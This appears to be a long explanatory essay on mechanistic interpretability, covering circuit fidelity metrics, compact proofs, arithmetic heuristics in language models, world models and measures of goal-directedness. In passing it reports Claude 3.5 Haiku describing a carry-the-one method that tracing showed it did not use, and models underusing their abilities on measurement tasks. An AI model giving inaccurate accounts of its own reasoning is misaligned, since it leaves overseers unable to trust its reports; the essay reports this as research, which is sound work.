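In the second task, GPT-2 small had to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not *X* and *Y*)", with 64 possible inputs. One way is to work out the bracket and then apply the outer "not". Another is to use De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, which turns the example into "*X* or not *Y*". At layer 10 and perfect fidelity, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs, while some combinations covered 75 per cent and one covered 88 per cent. At a fidelity threshold of 0.8, every algorithm, single or combined, covered all 64 inputs. That threshold is not demanding here, because the answer can only be true or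 false and many swaps give the predicted answer by chance.

The scoring favours combinations in two ways. First, strength doesn't include the information needed to specify which inputs belong to which algorithm. If no short rule describes the groups, sorting inputs among three algorithms can take 1.6 bits per input, much like the adder's list of exceptions. Second, the threshold applies only within each group, so swaps between inputs in different groups don't count. With two groups of 500, that leaves out half of all pairs. A combination would be more convincing if its groups followed a simple rule and swaps between groups also worked.

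### Virtues besides simplicity and fidelity

People want more from an explanation than simplicity and fidelity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect fourteen "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. They test the list on an extreme case, a trace of every calculation a network performs on an input.

| Virtue | An explanation has it if it... | Does the complete trace have it? |
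|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanism | gives a step-by-step chain of causes | Yes |
| Accuracy | makes the observed data probable | Yes |
| Precision | makes narrow predictions | Yes |
| Descriptiveness | fits each observation taken singly | Yes |
| Power | makes narrow predictions about single observations | Yes |
| Consistency | contains no contradiction | Yes |
| Falsifiability | makes predictions that could fail | Yes |
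| Co-explanation | fits observations jointly better than singly | No |
| Unification | predicts connections between observations | No |
| Prior plausibility | agrees with background theory | No |
| Simplicity | is short, or posits little | No |
| Fruitfulness | predicts new data | No |
| Being hard to vary | gets worse with any small change | No |
| Lawfulness | appeals to general laws | No |

The trace has seven of the fourteen virtues, yet hardly anyone would call it a good explanation, so counting virtues is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important, and they reject the trace mainly because it is not simple. The verdict on fruitfulness is debatable, because someone who has the weights can predict the network's answer to any new input perfectly, but only by running the network.

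Their formula for being hard to vary leads back to description length. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k* measures complexity. If *k* is the explanation's length in bits and the logarithm has base 2, the first term is minus the number of bits needed to encode the data with the explanation's help. A hard-to-vary explanation is then one whose total description length no small edit can reduce. The adder's 200-bit rule qualifies if every small change to it costs more bits than it saves in exceptions.

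Researchers disagree about how to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Under the first measure, a 200-bit rule and a 2,000-bit rule each count as one extra rule. The choice of measure matters for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into a few active "features" chosen from a large dictionary. If researchers count only the active features, they have no reason to stop enlarging the dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring bits instead gives a principled way to choose its size.

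A short description can still be useless to a reader. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by the same two authors, points out that a compressed zip file doesn't obviously give more understanding than the original. The paper also separates "behavioural" from "explanatory" faithfulness, which correspond to behavioural and internal fidelity. It defines explanatory faithfulness layer by layer and for a given distribution of inputs, so an account of the adder could have high internal fidelity on sums that don't involve carrying and low fidelity on sums that do.

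### Proof length and guaranteed accuracy

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs especially promising because the method scores simplicity and accuracy together. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. A proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and an argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The proof is shorter if the program needs fewer operations, and the bound is tighter if the number is closer to the true accuracy.

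Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The networks gave larger numbers more attention, the weight that determines how much each position contributes to the output, and then copied the number that got the most. An increase of 1 in a number multiplied its attention by about 3.4. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that relied on this account to different degrees.

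| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on every simplified version of the sequence 10, 25, 60, 40, such as 10, 10, 60, 40 and 25, 25, 60, 40, it must also be right on the sequence itself. Checking only the simplified versions makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers it by 25 points.

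For proofs of equal length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the network's attention fitted the simplified account more closely. This is only moderate support for using the guarantee's tightness to measure internal fidelity, because even in the clearest case the fit accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between networks.

An explanation with a guarantee of 70 per cent may still be right about the other 30 per cent, because the proof has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network do as much harm as they could. In the real network they do very little. The score also partly measures the skill of whoever writes the proof, since the last two rows of the table use the same account of the network and differ only in the algebra.

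Worst-case assumptions become more costly as networks get deeper. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error in one layer by

ε(*l*) ≤ *K* ε(*l* − 1) + δ,

where ε(*l* − 1) is the bound for the layer before, *K* is the most by which a layer can magnify a difference, and δ is the new error that the explanation adds. If *K* is 2 and δ is 0.01 in every layer, the bound after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23, about a thousand times the error added in a single layer. The actual errors might largely cancel, but a proof can use that only if someone knows why they cancel.

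People have had to write the proofs by hand for each network and task. The same paper also tries to remove this obstacle by building the proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. This gave useful guarantees for individual parts of layers, but not for a whole language model, even a small one trained on children's stories. The work also produced a measure of how much features interact. When the researchers trained crosscoders to keep interactions low, the strongest feature at each unit preserved 63 per cent of what the full set of features recovered, compared with 10 per cent for ordinary crosscoders.

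Another approach proves that an explanation agrees with the network, without proving that the network is accurate. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for circuits, the subsets of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe carry out a task. In image models, its algorithms find circuits that provably give the same result as the full model across a continuous region of inputs. This guarantee better suits a faulty system like the adder, because an explanation that reproduces the system's mistakes should score well.

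### Averages hide rare failures

Most researchers test circuits without proofs. They keep the circuit, replace the signals from the rest of the model, and measure how closely the output matches the full model's on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead looked for the inputs on which three well-known circuits did worst.

One circuit completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Ann". Another completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. For each circuit, the researchers combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 sets of replacement signals. They measured KL divergence, which is 0 when the circuit gives the same probabilities as the full model and rises as the probabilities grow further apart.

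| Task | Average divergence | Exceeded in 1% of cases | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The names circuit often did worst when the sentence was about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. By contrast, the years circuit gave the same top answer as the full model even in its ten worst cases. The test was harsher than earlier ones because the replacement signals could come from a sentence with a different place and object as well as different names, which probably raised the averages too.

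Finding rare failures takes large samples. A random test of 1,000 inputs will miss a failure that affects one input in 1,000 37 per cent of the time. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that putting a reliable upper limit on the worst 1 per cent of divergences takes about 1,000 to 1,700 samples, depending on the confidence required. For the worst 0.1 per cent, with higher confidence and a finer margin, it takes about 31,000. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on what the explanation is for.

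### Scores that depend on the test

Fidelity scores also depend on how researchers replace the signals from the rest of the network. They can set them to zero, use an average over many prompts, or copy the signals from another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried such variations on the names circuit. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Other reasonable choices gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0.

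The fidelity score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. The first method gives a perfect score even though the circuit gets the margin wrong on both prompts.

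Miller and colleagues argue that some of the variation is legitimate, because different replacements test different things. Replacing signals with zeros removes even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply it. Using an average over similar prompts keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose the name. They demonstrated the effect on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one, a certain connection matters only because it carries each token's position. Zeros destroy that information, but signals from another prompt preserve it, so the connection belongs to the correct circuit only when zeros are used. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuits, but all three found them perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit as to search for it.

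This defence does not cover cases in which the worse of two circuits for the same task gets the higher score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on their fidelity scores and on how well they reproduced the model's answers to new prompts. Among circuits from four automatic search methods, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on new prompts in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs. For edited versions of the years circuit, this happened in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. In the pairs where this happened with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

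Geng and colleagues attribute this to the altered signals that the circuit receives from the rest of the network. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. But their test on new prompts also used replacement signals from other prompts, because a circuit cannot run without some input from the parts around it. The result therefore shows that the tests disagree, but it is weaker evidence that one ranking is right.

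*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many tests keep every outgoing connection from the chosen parts, including connections the search never identified, which can also inflate a circuit's score. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping in different examples with the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes this kind of instability, which comes from using a limited sample, from sensitivity to the method. More data should reduce the instability but won't remove the sensitivity to the method.

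Measurements of simplicity are no more stable than those of fidelity. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the names circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The replacement method and the altered prompts together accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), so a researcher could make the explanation look simpler just by changing those two settings.

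Mahale then summarised each circuit in a short statement of which layers carried out the computation and how widely it was spread. Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the computation in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones. Using the same fidelity measure throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59 per cent. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the disagreement fell to 27 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The searches do find something real, at least for this one model and task, but they don't locate it precisely.

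## Explaining a system by the rules of thumb it uses

The description "it adds, but loses certain carries" applies only if the adder has a procedure for carrying, and it may not have one. The network could reach its sums by combining many heuristics, rules of thumb that work on some inputs and fail on others. One rule might favour answers ending in 5 whenever the ones digits are 7 and 8. Another might favour answers between 90 and 110 whenever both numbers are near 50. Neither rule performs addition, but together they leave only 95 and 105 as strong candidates for 47 + 58, and a slight preference for one of these determines the answer.

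The best argument for explaining a network by its rules of thumb is that the same rules would account for both its right and wrong answers. An idealised account needs separate evidence of slips or interference to explain the errors. An engineer who knew the rules could see why the network gets 47 + 58 wrong, find the other sums that depend on the same weak rules, and expect errors wherever no rule applies.

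### Thousands of small rules

The most detailed evidence for such an account comes from Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), who studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, language models from 2021 to 2024, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with a single token, so they couldn't write out any reasoning. The findings may not apply to current models when they work through a sum in writing or run code. The smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, got 97 per cent of additions right for numbers up to 300, the same as the invented adder. GPT-J got 23 per cent right.

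The researchers first looked for the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. They applied interchange interventions to one part at a time, with source prompts such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities shifted towards the source's answer. In the smaller Llama 3, a few attention heads (parts that copy information from one position in the text to another) brought the numbers and the operation to the final position. Starting about halfway through the network, layers of neurons, which process each position separately, then produced the answer there. When the researchers replaced everything else with averages, the model kept 96 per cent of its score for the right answer.

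Nikankin and colleagues then ranked single neurons in the same way. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough for correct arithmetic. The researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers up to 300, and many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the tokens for those answers.

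| Type of heuristic | When a neuron of this type is active |
|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has a certain digit in a certain place, such as 6 in the tens |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same |
| Several results | The answer to a division is one of two to four unrelated numbers |

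A program sorted the neurons into these types. If a heuristic covered 1,000 prompts, for example, the program took the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted a match if the heuristic covered more than 60 per cent of them. It matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. This result is less impressive because the program could choose from many intervals, eleven divisors and many digit patterns, and because the researchers set the 60 per cent threshold after checking matches by hand. Running the same program on an untrained network would show how many matches arise by chance.

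Switching off neurons gave stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. Many answers stayed correct because several heuristics support each one. For each prompt, the researchers then switched off neurons from all the heuristics that cover it, which reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that don't.

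The results on errors are much weaker. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristics covered the prompts it got wrong, although they had suspected that too few did. The heuristics' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower on those prompts, but a slight difference in averages isn't enough to predict which sums will fail. It also leaves out the support for wrong answers, and the model errs when one of those gets more support than the right answer. The main advantage claimed for heuristics, that they explain errors and successes together, has therefore mostly not been shown.

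### Two routes to 95

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time, adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to this and other tasks. The researchers found two main routes to the answer. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other finds the last digit, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Together, these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

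If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85. So a poor estimate, like a lost carry, can make an answer wrong by exactly 10. The adder's answer of 95 for 47 + 58 could come from losing the carry or from estimating 98 instead of 105. But a lost carry affects only sums that carry, and it always makes the answer too small. Poor estimates could also cause mistakes on sums without a carry, such as 46 + 53, or make an answer too large, such as 115 instead of 105. Since all the adder's mistakes are on sums that carry, they fit the lost carry better.

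When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The tracing showed the same two routes as before, with no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence that it uses the school algorithm, even when its answer is right.

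The researchers tested the two routes by reversing the activity of chosen features (the units of their analysis). Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the match between 98 and 9 + 9 may be partly luck. Reversing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit route, as the account predicts.

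Part of this untidiness comes from what networks are made of. Before a feature applies its threshold, its input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, *f*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) + *q*(*y*). It follows that

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

Suppose a feature is active when *f* is positive, and *f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4). If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect only sums of 5. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the network needs an intermediate step. Haiku's intermediate features work like entries in an addition table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

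That table entry is also useful outside sums. It was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Because the entry works in such varied contexts, it is closer to part of a general method than to a memorised answer.

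### Keeping the unexplained part in view

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the Anthropic researchers traced features in a replacement network instead. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers of neurons using few active features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

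An error of that size matters because mistakes in one layer affect the next. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement network chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers had excluded tokens that the model predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore add back what the replacement misses. If a layer's true output is *y* and the features reproduce *ŷ*, the error term is

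*e* = *y* − *ŷ*.

Adding the error term *e* at every layer and position makes the corrected network match the original exactly on that prompt. This guarantees perfect behavioural fidelity, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. The error terms appear in the resulting diagram as sources of influence with no inputs and no interpretation, so the diagram shows where the unexplained residual enters the computation, unlike a list of wrong answers.

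Two scores measure how much of the diagram the features explain. The stricter is the share of influence on the output that can be traced through features back to the prompt. The more lenient gives partial credit for each important step whose inputs come from features rather than error terms. In one example, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 when each layer had a separate transcoder. Simplifying a diagram for human readers lowers its score. Cutting one from 236 elements to 27 reduced the lenient score from 0.87 to 0.58.

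When Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware, the diagram consisted almost entirely of error terms at the scrambled words, so it couldn't show how the model recognised the request. The method also leaves gaps that don't appear as errors, because it copies the original model's attention instead of explaining it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the diagram traced the answer "B" to a feature marking B as correct, but not to whatever had identified 1945 as the right year. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from those successes.

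The tool may also make a computation look more like a set of parallel shortcuts than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that training a transcoder to use few active features can push it to replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, the two kinds of transcoder sometimes lead to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. This is less of a concern for addition, because Nikankin and colleagues found similar rules by examining neurons directly. Outsiders can also now test the method more widely, because several groups have rebuilt it for open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report.

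### Addition on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied three mid-sized models, including GPT-J, and found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which records a number's size along its length and its position on several circles. On a circle of ten, 36 is six-tenths of a turn and 59 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. A network can combine the angles with the identity

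cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*.

Circles of different sizes can correct one another. A simple version with circles of ten and a hundred would give each candidate answer *c* for *a* + *b* the score

cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/10) + cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/100).

For 36 + 59, the answer 95 scores 2, while 94, 96, 85 and 105 each score about 1.81. The circle of ten separates 95 from 94 and 96, and the circle of a hundred separates it from nearby numbers ending in 5, such as 85 and 105. Both circles give 195 the same score as 95, so the network also needs the number's size to tell them apart.

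The trigonometric account largely describes the same computation as the heuristics. The circle of ten serves the same function as the last-digit rules, and the larger circle and the length of the helix serve the same function as the range rules. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method, but some important features don't fit that method, such as those for answers that begin with the digit 9. Nikankin and colleagues also accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

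The trigonometric account is therefore the more idealised description, and it leaves the neurons it doesn't fit unexplained. It still describes the algorithm, because it specifies how the network represents and combines numbers. Unlike a list of separate rules, it also predicts that if researchers rotate the internal angle on the circle of ten by a tenth of a turn, the last digit of every answer will rise by one. If the circle only summarises many independent neurons, the change should work for some sums and fail for others.

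### Maps with missing streets

Other tasks raise the same question about models of the world. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without the rules or a view of the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues withheld from training every game that began with one opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in them. They could read the state of the board from the model's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. When they altered this internal record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

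The model had learned something like a map of the board, along with many local rules. One rule updates the map for certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Late in the game, other rules favour moves that are common at that stage, such as those at the edge. Towards the end, the model seemed to rely less on its map, perhaps because simpler rules take less computation when few moves remain.

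Keyon Vafa and colleagues found larger gaps in models of routes and orbits. Transformers trained on taxi directions in New York nearly always produced legal turns, but the street map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist, and the models handled detours badly. A person who knows only the usual turns, and has no accurate map, may not recover from a detour either. Another transformer predicted the paths of planets well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict forces, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

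In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. He counts a regularity as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and a system that has only memorised its examples has none.

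His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems often do understand in this sense, but in fragments. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject, and they rely on many pieces that are each reliable in a narrow range of cases, instead of a few reusable principles. Othello-GPT only partly fits this description. Its record of the board corresponds closely to the real board, though it marks discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The fragments are in the rules connected to that record.

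Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that such mechanisms run in parallel, and that a bad one can outweigh a good one. In one study they describe, researchers found a mechanism in a language model that correctly handled the logical form of syllogisms. But the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were implausible, such as "All vegetations are institutions", because mechanisms that respond to content outweighed the logical one. Describing this model as a reasoner that sometimes slips would be partly right, but it would leave out the mechanisms that cause the slips, which are needed to predict which arguments the model will reject.

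### When a list amounts to a rule

A defender of idealised explanation can reply that a long list of heuristics may just be how a network carries out a single rule. Freeborn notes that a network built from units of the form max(0, *n*) divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a separate linear formula in each. One that had learned to square numbers from 0 to 4 might use these:

| Input | Formula |
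|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | *x* |
| 1 to 2 | 3*x* − 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 5*x* − 6 |
| 3 to 4 | 7*x* − 12 |

Suppose a network approximates squaring with four linear formulas, one for each interval between neighbouring whole numbers from 0 to 4. For 2.5 it gives 6.5 instead of 6.25, and its error between 0 and 4 is never more than 0.25. Halving the width of the intervals would cut the largest error to a quarter of that. Over this range, "it squares the number" is the better explanation, because someone who knew only the four formulas would miss what they have in common. But if the last formula continues beyond 4, the network gives 58 for 10 instead of 100, and using more formulas between 0 and 4 would barely reduce that error. Whether the network can be described as squaring therefore depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover.

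Training can also replace a list of memorised answers with a general rule, as it did in the small transformer that learned modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz describe how its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes through the data. At various stages of training, Neel Nanda and colleagues disabled the mechanism that applied the rule to see what memorisation could do alone, then disabled everything else to test the mechanism by itself. Networks made this change consistently only when training included a penalty on large weights. The penalty removed the memorised answers once the mechanism had formed.

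Nobody has seen a general method replace heuristics for ordinary addition in the large models. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia from step 23,000 of its training, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. Heuristics produced most of the correct answers throughout. Those still present at the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution at earlier stages. The model was refining its set of heuristics, with no sign that a general method was taking over. The comparison is imperfect, since Pythia still got only 30 per cent of additions right at the end, and a more accurate model might have developed differently.

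Testing Llama 3 on larger numbers would be an ambiguous way to tell whether it uses a rule or a list. The model receives numbers up to 999 as single tokens and splits longer ones, so a failure on 1,200 + 345 could come from the unfamiliar format. A cleaner experiment would train a small model on addition while withholding every sum in which both numbers lie between 60 and 69. A model that had learned a single method of addition should still solve these sums. Separate rules for size and last digit might produce a recognisable error, with the last digit right and the tens wrong.

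Disabling parts of the network can also distinguish a shared method from a set of heuristics. Disabling part of a shared method should reduce accuracy on all sums about equally, while disabling one heuristic should mainly affect the sums it covers. The results from Llama 3 favour heuristics, although accuracy also fell somewhat on sums the disabled heuristics did not cover.

Researchers could predict the model's mistakes on sums they had not yet run by adding up the heuristics' support for every candidate answer, right or wrong. If the heuristics correctly predicted that the model would return 95 for 47 + 58 and 99 for 46 + 53, and did as well on hundreds of other sums, that would justify using the longer explanation.

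## Explaining a system as an agent with goals and beliefs

Predicting a language model's sums from its heuristics would mean tracking thousands of neurons. People predict one another from much less information, by considering goals and beliefs, and the same method can work for an AI system. Suppose an AI assistant books train journeys, and its user has to reach another city by noon. If a storm closes the direct line, we expect the assistant to find another route. If its timetable is out of date, we expect it to book a train that no longer runs. We can make both predictions from a goal (getting the user there by noon) and a belief (what the timetable shows), and we would predict the same of a human travel agent.

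The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance. The predictor attributes to a system the goals and beliefs it ought to have in its situation, then expects it to do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. This is the most idealised kind of explanation, because it assumes that the system's beliefs are consistent, that its goals stay the same from one occasion to the next, and that it works out what follows from its beliefs and goals. No person fully meets these conditions, but assuming them lets the predictor deal with new situations without knowing anything about the system's internals.

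Explaining a simple system as an agent adds nothing. "The adder wants to give the right sum" predicts the same answers as "it adds", and is wrong about the same 300 pairs. Someone could explain the errors as false beliefs, such as the network believing that 47 + 58 is 95, but 300 false beliefs would only restate the list of exceptions.

### Patterns that survive noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, even if nobody has found that description. His example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. A program printed the same black bars in all of them but added more random noise to some than to others. Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise changed only nine dots, describing the bars and listing those nine takes far fewer bits, since each position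 needs about 10. A pattern can therefore be real even if some of the data don't fit it.

A pattern can have only so many exceptions. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them one at a time takes about 2,200 bits, which is more than copying the picture takes. The most efficient code for the same errors takes about 730 bits, so describing the picture as bars with errors still saves some bits. If half the dots are wrong, no code saves any bits and the pattern is gone.

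Often we don't care which dots are wrong, so it is enough to send the description "bars with 25 per cent noise". Two pictures with different wrong dots then count as the same pattern.

Dennett thinks that beliefs and goals are real in this way. He compares them to centres of gravity, which help us predict how an object moves but are not parts of it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs must be structures in the brain. Predictions based on beliefs and goals can be loose. Dennett estimates that treating a chess opponent as someone who wants to win usually rules out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves. With 30 legal moves, that leaves about three. The predictor will often be wrong about the exact move, but needs about 3.3 fewer bits to specify each move than someone who has no idea what the opponent wants.

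### How far a goal explains behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a measure. They imagine a mouse with cheese to its left or right, which moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To predict the mouse from its goal, they use the least committal model of an imperfect cheese-seeker, which moves towards the cheese with probability

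e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β sets how reliably it pursues the goal. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives 0.8. The score is the average log probability that this model assigns to the mouse's moves, minus what a coin toss would assign:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum. Knowing the goal therefore reduces the information needed to record this mouse's moves by about 28 per cent.

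This is close to the test with the dots, except that the score doesn't account for how much information it takes to state the goal. That matters when the researcher has to search for an unknown goal, because a large enough set of candidates will contain one that fits almost any behaviour. The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would get 0.19 too, since its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident.

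A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong heights. It could measure each block any number of times. The researchers separately tested how well the model could estimate a single block's height, then used those errors to simulate the tower it should be able to build. The score is the real tower's gain over random towers divided by the simulated tower's gain. If random towers average 15.0 cm, the simulated tower is 17.4 cm and the real one is 16.2 cm, the score is 1.2/2.4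 = 0.5.

Most of the models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests the score measures something stable about them.

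It is less clear what the calculation measures. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and such a model could be pursuing that goal very well. The calculation also assumes that the model understands how the smaller tasks fit together. The researchers checked this by reading the models' reasoning, and had to prompt some models to consider more than their first idea.

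### Preferences that predict choices

A researcher can try to infer a goal from a system's choices instead of starting from one. An agent whose preferences are complete and consistent chooses as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the outcome with the highest utility. Consistency requires, for example, that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

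*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports an experiment in which 23 language models chose between pairs of outcomes. The researchers used each model's choices to fit a utility to each outcome, treating choices as partly random but more predictable when the gap in utility was larger. The fitted utilities matched the choices better in larger models, and the paper concludes that coherent values emerge with scale.

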